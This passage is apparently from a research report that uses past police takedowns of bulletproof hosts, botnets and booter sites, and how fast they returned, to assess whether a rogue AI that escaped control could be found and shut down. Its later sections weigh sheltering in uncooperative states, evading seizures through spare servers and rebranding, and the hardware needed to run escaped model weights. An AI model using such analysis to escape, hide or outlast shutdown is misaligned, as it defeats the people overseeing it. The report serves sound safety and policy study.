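Some takedowns needed only one state to seize the machines. Zservers, also called XHost, was a bulletproof host based in Russia whose customers included the ransomware groups Conti and LockBit. On 11 February 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia announced sanctions against it and two Russians who allegedly ran it. The next day, Amsterdam police raided its premises in the city, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam police raid office tied to alleged Russian cybercrime outfit ZServers*. Kovacs reported in *127 Servers of Bulletproof Hosting Service Zservers Seized by Dutch Police* that they took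 127 servers offline and arrested nobody.

Kovacs dates the start of the Dutch inquiry to a year before the raid and NL Times to somewhat more than a year, while Techzine's *Dutch police capture 127 bulletproof cybercrime servers* (2025) mentions two years of preparation. All three periods are far shorter than the five years German police spent on CyberBunker. But German prosecutors convicted eight people, while the Dutch police had only the servers when they announced the seizure. The sanctions probably contributed little to the raid, since police had been preparing it for at least a year, but the raid and the sanctions together hit the host's servers and its money in the same week.

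The Dutch seizure of about 250 physical servers in November 2025 involved even less diplomacy. A regional cybercrime team from the east of the country carried it out, and police had arrested nobody when they announced it. Police did not name the host, but *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* (Paganini, 2025) cites press reports that servers used by CrazyRDP, which rented out remote computers without asking for identification, had gone offline after a seizure in The Hague. During the same week, Dutch officers searched nine data centres and took 83 servers for Operation Endgame, an international campaign, but police said the two investigations were unrelated, according to teiss' *Dutch police seize hundreds of servers in takedown of criminal hosting network*.

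Operations involve more states when they also target people or when control is spread out. In March 2026, eight countries acted against a website that sold criminals access to internet addresses in 102 countries, according to Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026). A month later, German police and investigators from 21 countries closed dozens of booters, searched 16 places, some of them in Brazil, and arrested three people in Poland, according to F-NEWS's *Operation "Power Off"* (2026). The investigators were also pursuing the booters' customers, who can live anywhere.

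The Netherlands recurs in these cases. It housed the machines of Zservers and of another host seized in November 2025, as well as two of Emotet's three main servers for the last four months before the takeover. Criminal operators seem to value Dutch data centres enough to accept the risk of Dutch police, probably because the centres are well connected, though none of the operators has explained the choice. For police, this means that one capable and willing state can sometimes do the work of many. Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers* calls Dutch law weak and says it makes such hosts difficult to close.

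### Operation Endgame

Most of the operations so far had to assemble their partners for one case, but Operation Endgame keeps a group of states together from one target to the next. It goes after the loaders, password stealers and similar tools that ransomware groups use to get into a victim's network. Eurojust has supported it since 2022, and the first raids took place in May 2024.

| Action | Main targets | States taking part | Servers | Domains | Arrests or warrants announced |
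|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | 7 | over 100 | over 2,000 | 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Qakbot, TrickBot and five others | 7 | about 300 | 650 | 20 warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 8 | 1,025 | 20 | 1 arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 8 | 326 | 142 | none |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 9 | 235 | 257 | none |

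The figures for the first action come from Fortune (2024), those for the second from Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, and those for the later ones from Eurojust, Piracy Monitor and Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026). They are not always consistent. For June 2026, Eurojust lists eight states, but the campaign's website lists six.

Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and the United States took part in all five actions. Ukraine took part in the first, when police arrested three suspects there and one in Armenia. Russia took part in none. According to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*, the campaign had secured or frozen more than €270 million and produced 47 arrest warrants by November 2026. The announcements of the five actions mention only five arrests. Endgame has become good at seizing machines, but it catches the people behind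 them much less often.

A standing group can use material from one action in the next. In 2024 police seized a database of customers of Smokeloader, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, and used it to find and question some of them. A standing group can also hit the same target again quickly. StealC, a password stealer, lost servers in June 2026. Its operators adapted their infrastructure and started again, but the German police and their partners mapped the new network and hit it in November, less than five months after the first action, which had taken the group about two years or more to prepare.

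Takedowns also depend on companies, and on police acting without being asked by the owners of affected systems. In June 2026 Microsoft targeted Amadey and StealC together because criminals used Amadey to get into computers and StealC to steal from them. Meanwhile, Dutch police removed malware from hacked websites and then told the owners, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. The partners cleaned 14,971 sites, including those of restaurants and car repair shops.

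Wilde and Landi's interviewees thought takedowns were worth doing for the trust and routine they built among police forces. A group like Endgame for rogue AI would partly answer the complaint that no agency is responsible, and its members would already know whom to call and what each country's law allowed. But Endgame's actions have been five to twelve months apart, on dates the police chose. Nobody has shown that the group could assemble in a day or two against a spreading AI system.

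### When a state will not help

Media Land, the St. Petersburg bulletproof host that the United States and its allies sanctioned in November 2025, is a good test of what governments can do without Russia's cooperation. The FBI investigated it for seven years before a grand jury indicted its alleged operators in December 2024, according to emailexpert, an industry website. Prosecutors unsealed the charges in 2026, and the US government offered up to $10 million for information, according to The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service*. Prosecutors allege that victims lost more than $62 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

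Sanctions, charges and a reward make it harder for Media Land to use banks and find suppliers, and they restrict its owners' travel, but they do not shut down servers in St. Petersburg. Prosecutors allege that the company also had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, and police in the last three countries could seize any equipment there.

Announcing sanctions can also give the target time to prepare. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that news of planned EU sanctions on the people behind the Stark Industries host leaked nearly two weeks early, and that they moved its assets to a new company in the meantime. (Dutch police arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers from that network in May 2026.)

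Police can wait for a suspect to travel. Aleksei Volkov, of St. Petersburg, broke into American companies and sold the access to ransomware groups. Italian authorities arrested him and sent him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 81 months in prison in March 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The main suspect behind VenomRAT, a remote-control program, was in Greece when police caught him. Such arrests depend on a person making a mistake or not knowing about the charges. An AI might have human helpers who make that mistake, but the AI itself has no reason to travel.

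The remaining option is to go after the network that connects the host to everyone else. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host, sold a protection plan under which it would move a customer's servers to another shell company if police made an official request. On 28 October 2026 the US government announced that it had seized Virtualine's main domain. Dutch police took dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Within hours, the operators said on a second domain that they could rebrand and carry on, perhaps in a day or less. The security company Silent Push found that parts of the network remained reachable but few other networks still carried its routes, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider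 that promised to shield criminals* (2026).

Silent Push also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their autonomous system numbers in the previous twelve months. Removing these numbers puts a lot of pressure on hosts without a raid in an uncooperative state, but the pressure has to continue indefinitely because a host can get a new number within a week. Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) cites a warning by the analysis firm TRM Labs that the FBI's action had disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down.

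Armed forces can act where police can't. In 2020 US Cyber Command reportedly hacked the TrickBot botnet to protect the presidential election. The LessWrong user who expected Cyber Command to deal with an escaped model had this kind of operation in mind. TrickBot survived and reinstalled Emotet a year later. Wilde and Landi also warn that military operations against criminals abroad might provoke more attacks than they prevent.

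### Could a rogue AI shelter in one country?

The best evidence for the view that an uncooperative state could block a takedown is the Emotet case. Dutch police were locked out of the botnet's main servers in Russia for about five months, and they got in only because the operators moved two of them.

Criminals often operate from one country and keep their machines in another. Deutschlandfunk's *Cyberkriminalität* (2026) reports that German authorities seized the servers of RedVDS, a service that rented computers to fraudsters, in January 2026, when the suspects were thought to be in the Middle East. Police could stop the service without reaching the suspects. If an AI ran entirely on machines inside a state that refused to help, police elsewhere would have no servers within reach to seize.

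Yet criminals seem to find it inconvenient to stay in the states that shelter them. Emotet's operators left Russia with their servers, and Zservers and allegedly Media Land placed machines in western countries whose police were hunting them. They would presumably have stayed at home if doing so had no drawbacks. An AI might have the same reason to operate abroad if it wanted to earn money, reach victims or rent more computing power there, but not if it only wanted to survive.

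It also matters why a state refuses to cooperate. Russia has little to lose from hosting people who rob foreigners, and Wilde and Landi note that some criminal groups have strong allegiances to the state in which they operate. A government might worry much more about a system on its own territory that nobody controlled. It might also hope to capture or use the system, or disbelieve the foreigners who reported it. We can't judge from the police record which response is more likely, because no state in these cases was sheltering something that threatened the state itself.

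Other governments could still clear the AI out of their own territory. In 2022 the FBI deleted malware from computers in Cyclops Blink, a botnet that American authorities linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The FBI did not need Russia's help to do this. But in January 2024 it had to do the same to another botnet the GRU was using, this one built from home and office routers. An AI with a safe base could likewise keep taking over machines abroad, and police in each country would have to keep removing it for as long as the base survived.

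## How often, and how soon, do disabled services come back?

Most of the disabled services that researchers have followed came back in some form, some within hours and others after most of a year. Operators can start again even after police seize every server the police know about.

In this section, a service has returned if its operators, code or customers are active again. One can be active without the others. Emotet's code came back, but nobody has established who ordered the rebuild. Qakbot's operators allegedly carried on for a time without their botnet.

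The best evidence on how often disabled services come back concerns booters, which are sites that sell denial-of-service attacks, because one group of researchers followed every booter site that police seized in two rounds. Famous botnets are a poor basis for an estimate because security companies seldom write about malware that doesn't come back.

### The booter seizures of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues measured the effects of these seizures in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025).

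Some of these researchers had helped with the operation by visiting the working booters every Monday, testing them and ranking them by size, so that police could go after the largest. In return they got unusually good data. Police redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, which logged 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023. The researchers also watched the operators' channels on the messaging service Telegram, where booters announce their new addresses.

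Of the 48 booters that lost domains in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. A few took much longer, which raised the average to 66 hours. Nineteen of the 25 chose almost the same name, usually with a different ending. Some operators had spare domains ready, while others bought one after the seizure. They asked customers to register again and gave them extra days on their subscriptions to make up for the interruption.

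All 11 booters hit in May returned, half within 42 hours and some in about an hour. Nine had already lost a domain in December, so police were mostly dealing with operators who had shown they would not give up. The operators also seem to have learned to rebuild faster, as the typical time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from eight hours in December to two in May. They still took longer to return overall than in December, so they probably spent most of the time offline deciding whether to continue or waiting to see what police would do next. The numbers are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

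A disabled service can come back quickly if its operator is still free and still has his server, because he needs only another name and a way to tell his customers.

The operators' main difficulty was telling customers about the revived sites. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the December seizures. Two weeks after the seizures, visits to the revived sites had levelled off at about 5,000 a day, a loss that Vu and colleagues estimated at 80–90%. The May seizures cut visits to the revived sites by a further 70%, but this time traffic recovered within two weeks, apparently because the remaining customers were more determined.

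To find out whether the seizures reduced attacks, the researchers used four counts covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of honeypots, decoys that imitate the badly configured servers booters use to multiply their traffic. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre set up one network, and the other, AmpPot, has decoys in nine countries. The third count came from alerts that the security company NETSCOUT supplied from its customers' networks. The fourth came from the booters themselves, most of which advertise how many attacks they have carried out.

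After the December seizures, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in the Cambridge data and from about 80,000 to 40,000 in AmpPot's. Because attack numbers also change with the seasons, the researchers fitted a regression model that predicts each week's count from the long-term trend and the time of year. They then estimated how far the counts in the weeks after a seizure departed from that prediction.

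For December, the model estimates that the weekly count in the Cambridge data was 39% lower than it would otherwise have been (the coefficient is −0.499 on a log scale, and e^(−0.499) is about 0.61). The same calculation gives a fall of 43% for AmpPot, 16% for the kind of attack in NETSCOUT's data that booters most often use, and 13% for the booters' own figures. Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20–40%. The uncertainty is large, since the 95% confidence interval for the Cambridge estimate runs from 3% to 62%. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets.

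Even the December 2022 result is doubtful, because attacks often decline around the holidays. For Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, the same model estimates a fall of 37% in the Cambridge data and 18% in NETSCOUT's, almost the same as the falls a year later. The main reason to think that the seizures had an effect is that the other two datasets show no significant fall in 2021. Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound for the effect of the takedown.

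However much the seizures reduced attacks, the reduction lasted at most about six weeks. By February 2023 the Cambridge honeypots were recording more attacks than before the seizures.

The revived sites had lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered, so customers must have gone elsewhere or found other methods. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures but grew no faster than before, and small new booters filled the gap. By contrast, after police seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, the largest surviving booter absorbed much of the lost business. Attacks also recovered within a few weeks that time. About a quarter of the IP addresses that contacted the seized domains in 2022 and 2023 tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of an alternative.

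Both sides of the argument about rogue AI could cite these results. The booters that came back were much smaller, as the optimists would predict for an AI that police keep harassing. But total attacks were back to normal within weeks, which is closer to what Segerie fears, because taking down many booters did little good while others could replace them.

Police also tried methods other than seizure. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters. People who registered on them received a warning instead of an attack service, and some later received a visit in person. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months around the December seizures. After the agency revealed them in March 2023, users of a hacking forum warned one another to stay away from such sites. In an earlier campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, the agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling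 people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the adverts ended, but it lasted much longer than the effect of the seizures.

Fear may also explain why some of the 23 operators gave up. The day after the December seizures, one wrote that his illegal income was risky and that more police action was coming. Others offered their source code for sale or advertised for programming work.

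Months after the seizures, one account was still ordering three-hour attacks from a booter that no longer existed. The customer was probably a reseller whose software placed the orders automatically. Similarly, infected computers kept contacting CyberBunker's old addresses after the raid.

### Earlier studies of botnets

Research on botnets had already suggested that the effects of takedowns are short-lived. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work. The earliest study it describes concerns McColo, an American hosting company that served spammers and lost its connection to the internet in 2008. Richard Clayton examined the email of a medium-sized British internet provider and found a large drop in spam around the time of the shutdown, but some of the provider's spam filters worked less well afterwards. A later review by David Dittrich covered well-known botnet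 takedowns from 2009 to 2011 and concluded that criminals learn from each takedown to build something tougher, so the next one costs more.

In the most systematic of the older studies, Edwards and colleagues modelled how much spam came from each internet provider's network, including every takedown as a possible cause of change. The effects of most takedowns had largely faded after six weeks. The effects of operations that included a seizure seemed to last longest. The study also found that a takedown in one region could reduce crime in some other regions and increase it elsewhere.

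Vu and colleagues also found six weeks for booters, but the match may be a coincidence, because one study counted spam and the other counted attacks. The booter result is consistent with the finding that seizures last longer, because police seized mostly domain names, which are much easier to replace than a rack of servers holding the only copy of the data.

Ife and colleagues studied three malware operations that police had targeted in late 2015: Dridex, which stole banking details; Dorkbot, which spread through USB drives and instant messages; and Upatre, which only installed other malware. They used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software who had agreed to share them. The records covered 81.5 million downloads, taken from one day a week for a year. The researchers could see which servers delivered each kind of malware and how that changed after police acted.

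All three operations reacted by moving or carrying on. The study also found previously undocumented behaviour, including that Dridex installed competitors' malware and that Dorkbot and Upatre relied heavily on other malware to get onto computers. Emotet later came back through the same kind of reliance on other malware.

The records cover only one company's customers, and antivirus companies sometimes take months or years to recognise a malicious file. The researchers reduced the second problem by waiting three to four years before classifying the files, but this delay meant the study could not guide police at the time.

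Malware can stay on machines for years after a botnet is sinkholed. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of machines still carried Conficker, one of the largest botnets, years after its sinkholing, despite extensive efforts to clean them. Many routers infected with VPNFilter were still compromised two years after the authorities disrupted it. Neither botnet had returned by the definition used here, but anyone who found a way to control the infected machines could still have used them.

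### Spare servers

TrickBot, the botnet that later revived Emotet, survived because its operators could replace servers almost as fast as opponents could disable them. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against TrickBot's servers and worked with internet companies abroad to disable those outside the United States. Of the 69 servers it first targeted, Microsoft disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

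Disabling most of TrickBot's servers wasn't enough. An infected computer needs only one working server to obtain the addresses of new ones, so the few that remained could reconnect the rest of the botnet. Police avoided this problem with Emotet by changing the infected computers themselves. Operation Endgame was still pursuing TrickBot in May 2025.

The ransomware group LockBit resurfaced a week after the British-led operation against it in 2024, according to Vu and colleagues. They also mention an online harassment forum that several technology companies tried to shut down in late 2022. The companies acted quickly and competently and needed no warrants, but the forum recovered within a few months.

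### A host that moved before the authorities acted

The hosting company Stark Industries was never really offline. It appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russian-linked hacking groups soon used it heavily. On 20 May 2025 the European Union sanctioned the company and the two Moldovan brothers behind it.

The security company Recorded Future reconstructed the move from registry records, which show when each block of IP addresses changed hands. According to its report *One Step Ahead*, most of Stark's Russian address blocks went to UFO Hosting, a Russian company, on 13 April, 37 days before the sanctions. On 8 May, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service published details from a leaked list of the planned sanctions. Five days later, a new Moldovan company with ties to the brothers entered the registry, and it soon held Stark's network number. According to KrebsOnSecurity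 (2025), the new company used the same phone number as the brothers' older firm.

Nine days after the sanctions, the business announced that it was now called THE.Hosting. The new name belonged to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged that the sanctions were "largely ineffective" and did not cause lasting disruption to the service.

The leak can't explain all the transfers, since the first ones came almost a month before it. The owners may have had an earlier warning or just expected trouble. The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers but not their parent company, which could therefore keep holding the assets.

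Dutch investigators went after the successor a year later. On 18 May 2026 the FIOD, the Dutch agency for tax and financial crime, searched two data centres and three business premises, arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. It suspects them of helping a sanctioned company, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). That offence was not possible before 20 May 2025, so the lead time for this part of the case was under a year. That is short for a host of this size, perhaps because the FIOD only had to show who was doing business with whom, whereas the CyberBunker case required showing what the host knew about its customers' crimes.

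One of the two men founded MIRhosting, which connected WorkTitans to the internet. He denies trying to evade sanctions and told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026) reported that no court had convicted him or his company.

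Accounts differ on how much the raid achieved. From 19 May, customers complained that their servers were unreachable, and the host told them that its machines in the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and the United States were permanently lost. It promised replacements elsewhere, but some customers said they never received any, according to Хакер's *Правоохранительные органы Нидерландов изъяли 800 серверов из-за нарушения санкций ЕС* (2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine. It is unclear why a raid in the Netherlands would have destroyed servers in three other countries.

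Yet hostile traffic from the network continued after the raid, according to *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* by ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy servers. ELLIO had expected the traffic to stop on the day of the raid, but its decoys recorded about 20 attacking addresses on 18 May, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was the normal rate. Eight days after the raid, the network was still announcing 484 blocks of addresses to the rest of the internet. About a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen it use in the previous 90 days had disappeared, and none had reappeared under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk rather than relocated.

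ELLIO sells data on such threats, so it has an interest in showing that they persist, but others could check the public routing records. A more serious limit is that its evidence covers only eight days and a few dozen addresses. ELLIO also thinks that at least some of the scanning came from a customer other than NoName057(16), the pro-Russian group whose attacks had brought the host to public attention. Both accounts can be right if the raid took the servers that many small customers rented but did not reach some other customers' machines.

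MIRhosting said it had suspended its services to WorkTitans, which had depended on it for internet access. If the suspension included connectivity, another network must have agreed to carry WorkTitans' traffic.

NoName057(16) had already survived one takedown. In July 2025, police took down about 100 servers that it appeared to use, in an operation coordinated by Europol. Danish authorities linked the group to attacks on government bodies that November, so it took four months or less to return. The Next Web takes the 800 servers seized in 2026 as a sign that the group had rebuilt quickly, but this is weaker evidence because those servers belonged to a host with many customers, and their number can't be compared with the 100 taken down in 2025.

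Cian Heasley, a security consultant quoted by The Next Web, blames the time police take to get warrants. By the time investigators have them, he said, the operators have often copied the infrastructure elsewhere. Stark fits this pattern, except that its owners were preparing for sanctions rather than a raid.

### Machines that change hands

Sometimes a botnet's operators stay away but someone else takes over its devices. In 2025 an FBI takedown freed about 95,000 hacked devices, and the operators of a rival botnet, Aisuru, captured more than a quarter of them almost at once, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hamid's *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices*. The FBI's target was probably Rapper Bot, which sold denial-of-service attacks. The Justice Department says investigators searched the Oregon home of Rapper Bot's alleged operator on 6 August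 2025.

Botnet operators constantly scan the internet for unpatched devices and compete for them. When police cut a botnet off from its control server, the malware that might have kept competitors out may stop working.

By the definition used here, Rapper Bot did not return, because its operator, code and customers were gone. But the owners of the devices were no better off, and the victims of attacks may have been worse off. Prosecutors allege that Rapper Bot's largest attack may have exceeded six terabits (trillion bits) per second. KrebsOnSecurity reported that an Aisuru attack in October 2025 reached nearly 30 terabits per second, a record at the time. The captured devices can account for only part of the difference, because Aisuru had been growing since late 2024 and had many other sources of devices.

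Aisuru's operators also used it to start Kimwolf, the botnet of Android television boxes that Anthropic later used as a comparison in its study of self-copying models. Ordinary internet scans can't find devices behind home routers, but Kimwolf reached them through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through household connections. On 2 January 2026 the security company Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was exploiting, which slowed the botnet somewhat, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Other botnets copied the method and competed for the same devices.

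In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, the Justice Department said. American investigators seized domains, virtual servers and other control infrastructure, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. More than 20 other organisations helped, including Dutch police and Europol, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. The published accounts do not say when the investigation began, but Akamai, one of the companies involved, says it joined in late 2025, so the lead time was at least about three months.

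These accounts all date from the time of the takedown, so they can't show whether the botnets came back. They don't mention anyone removing the malware from the three million devices or fixing the weaknesses. Zach Edwards, a threat researcher at the security company Infoblox, described a merry-go-round of compromised devices, botnets and attacks to CyberScoop. If he is right, who controls the devices now matters more than whether the same botnets returned.

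The KV-botnet appears to have started coming back even after police cleaned infected machines. American officials say that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, used it to disguise the origin of its break-ins. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the malware from hundreds of home and office routers in the United States and blocked their connection to the botnet. But most of these routers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates, and the FBI's block lasted only until the owner restarted the router. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet from similar outdated routers. If this one company's observations are accurate, the operators needed at most about eleven months to begin rebuilding, and they could still use the same kind of router.

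Vu and colleagues report that scans trying the default passwords of one brand of router fell at about the time American authorities disrupted Moobot, another router botnet, but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Counting the returns

The table compares twelve operations. Lead times are missing where they could not be calculated from the published accounts. The number of states includes those named in the accounts as supplying evidence or support.

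| Operation | Lead time | States | Downtime | How the service came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBunker, September 2019 | about 5 years | Germany led | no known return | – |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | unknown | United States led | no clear gap | replacement servers |
| Emotet, January 2021 | 18 to 29 months for the two leading forces | 8 or 9 | 292 days | installed through TrickBot |
| 48 booters, December 2022 | unknown | 3 | median 19 hours for the 25 that returned | new domains |
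| 11 booters, May 2023 | under 5 months for the 9 hit before | 3 in the campaign | median 42 hours, all returned | new domains |
| Qakbot, August 2023 | unknown | 7 | 108 days | new version, operators still free |
| KV-botnet, December 2023 | unknown | 1 | up to 11 months, as reported | outdated routers infected again |
| Zservers, February 2025 | 1 to 2 years | 1 for the raid | unknown | – |
| Aisuru and three others, March 2026 | at least 3 months | 4 | unknown | – |
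| WorkTitans (successor to Stark), May 2026 | under 1 year | 1 | part of the network never went down | machines and addresses that the raid missed |
| StealC, June 2026 | about 2 years or more | 8 | under 5 months | operators rebuilt the network |
| Sality, August 2026 | 9 years | 4 | unknown | – |

In eight of the twelve operations, at least part of the service returned or never stopped. Of the other four, only CyberBunker has had enough time and scrutiny for its absence to be meaningful, and it was still closed after seven years. Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the remaining three came back.

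Involving more states or preparing for longer did not reliably keep a service down for longer. The operation against Emotet did both and kept it down for most of a year, but the KV-botnet may have been down just as long after an operation by one state. The table has too few cases, and they differ too much, to separate the effects of preparation from those of the target. For example, a host with its own building is harder to replace than a domain name, however many police forces take part.

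Two biases affect the count in opposite directions. The table favours famous services, and a service often becomes famous by returning. In May 2026, for example, Dutch authorities announced the end of a botnet of more than 17 million devices, which used 200 servers. A security researcher had reported it, and the hosting provider took it offline itself, according to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026). If that botnet stays offline, few people will write about it again, and there may be many similar cases.

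Some returns go unnoticed because operators change names. Martin (2026) reports in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that Virtualine, the bulletproof host whose operators said they could rebrand, was already using at least five other names. It could reopen under another name without anybody connecting the two. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* that Dutch police are now also looking for the customers whose data they obtained.

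The booter study largely avoids the first bias, because Vu and colleagues tracked every site that police seized. Across both rounds, police seized 50 different booters, and 27 of them (54%) returned after their first seizure. All nine that police seized a second time returned again. This pattern may not hold for botnets, whose operators have more to lose and more to rebuild.

### How much of the time can police keep a service offline?

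Police can act again if a service returns. If the service stays down for D days after each takedown, and police need P days after its return to prepare the next one, each cycle lasts D + P days and the service is offline for D/(D + P) of the time.

Emotet was down for 292 days. Police never took it down a second time, but if they had done so after two years (730 days) of preparation, starting when it returned, Emotet would have been offline for 292 of the 1,022 days between takedowns, or 29%. Two years is an assumption, though it lies between the Dutch and German lead times for the first operation.

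The share of time a service stays offline depends only on the ratio between how long its operators take to rebuild and how long police take to prepare the next operation. To keep a service offline half the time, police must prepare each operation as fast as the operators rebuild. To keep Emotet offline 90% of the time, they would have had to be ready to act again within 32 days of its return.

The FBI took down Qakbot in August 2023, and it was back after 108 days. Operation Endgame hit it again in May 2025, about 21 months after the first takedown. If it had no other interruptions, Qakbot was offline for about 17% of that period.

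The formula assumes that police start again from nothing when the service returns. If they keep working while it is down, they can act again sooner. If police had taken the same two years to prepare a second operation against Emotet but started on the day of the takedown, it would have been offline for 292 of every 730 days, or 40%. Police may also need less time once they know the operators and the software, as they did with StealC. If they had started when Emotet returned but needed only 150 days, it would have been offline for 66% of the time.

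Operators learn too. The rebuilt Emotet was better at recognising researchers' decoys, and the booter operators became faster at setting up new sites.

For booters, the result depends heavily on what is measured. The December seizures reduced attacks for about six weeks of the 142 days before the next round, or about 30% of the time, which is almost the same as the figure for Emotet. But attacks fell by only 20–40% during those weeks, so the average reduction over the 142 days was about 6–12%. The nine booters that police seized twice came back after a median of 27 hours, less than 1% of the interval between the seizures.

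The calculation also treats a service as fully restored on the day it reappears. That understates what police achieved, because the revived booters had lost most of their visitors and the rebuilt Emotet had far fewer infected computers than before. A better measure would track the service's size daily, as Vu and colleagues did with visits to the booters, but daily figures for most botnets have not been published.

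## Could police find and reach the machines a rogue AI would run on?

Police must find a service's machines to take it down, and must find them again each time it returns. In criminal cases they usually start from victims, complaints or an intercepted server. Whether they would have similar leads against a rogue AI depends partly on the hardware it needs, which could range from a row of data-centre servers to a single desktop computer.

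### How much hardware one copy needs

A model normally runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics chips that run it. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one.

In the LessWrong debate about whether escaped models could hide, one participant guessed that the weights of a leading model might take up 5 terabytes (TB) at four bits per parameter, which implies about 10 trillion parameters. Rental companies commonly offer servers with eight H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, for a total of 640 GB per server. One copy of the model would therefore need at least eight servers, or 64 chips. The participant allowed for eight to twelve servers, which is sensible because the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on.

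Another participant thought that an ordinary data-centre connection would probably, though not obviously, be fast enough to link the servers, so they would not need the special high-speed links of a supercomputer. Each server can hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next server, which the participant estimated takes about 32 kilobytes per token. A connection of 1 GB per second could therefore carry about 30,000 tokens per second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice. The participant assumed twenty servers, eight bits per parameter and a quarter of the model active for each token. The chips would be busy only 20–25% of the time.

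Even at that rate, one copy of the weights could serve many agents. If each agent used 50 tokens per second, 15,000 tokens per second would support 300 agents. If these estimates are right, a couple of dozen rented servers might be enough, whereas Tait thought that the strongest models needed something like a supercomputer.

Ordinary infected home computers would be far worse, and could not usefully run a model of 5 TB. A powerful gaming card has 24 GB of memory, so the model would need 209 of them, each in a different house. One slow home connection, uploading at 10 megabits per second, would limit the whole network to about 38 tokens (word fragments) per second. Each token would also have to pass through all 209 homes in turn, so an agent would wait about six seconds for each one at 30 milliseconds per step. The chain would break whenever someone switched off a computer.

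The 5 TB figure is a guess, because the companies with the strongest closed models do not publish the models' sizes. The sizes of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are easier to check. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The table gives the minimum hardware needed at four bits per parameter.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Minimum hardware |
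|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion parameters (the LessWrong guess) | 5 TB | 8 servers with 8 H100s each |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 500 GB | 1 server with 8 H100s |
| 26 billion (Anthropic's television-box experiment) | 13 GB | 1 gaming card |

The smaller the model, the more places police would have to search. The largest models would have to run in data centres or similar facilities, while the smallest in the table could run on any of millions of gaming computers. The smallest would also be much less capable, so a rogue AI that shrank itself to hide would become less dangerous.

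METR's 2024 post on rogue replication used 10,000 H100 equivalents as its scale of concern. That is 1,250 eight-chip servers, enough to run 156 copies of the 5 TB model. The first reports from CyberBunker mentioned 200 servers, the FIOD seized more than 800 in May 2026, and Operation Endgame disabled 1,025 in one action. Police could therefore probably handle 1,250 servers if they knew where the servers were.

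### What MaxiDed's records showed

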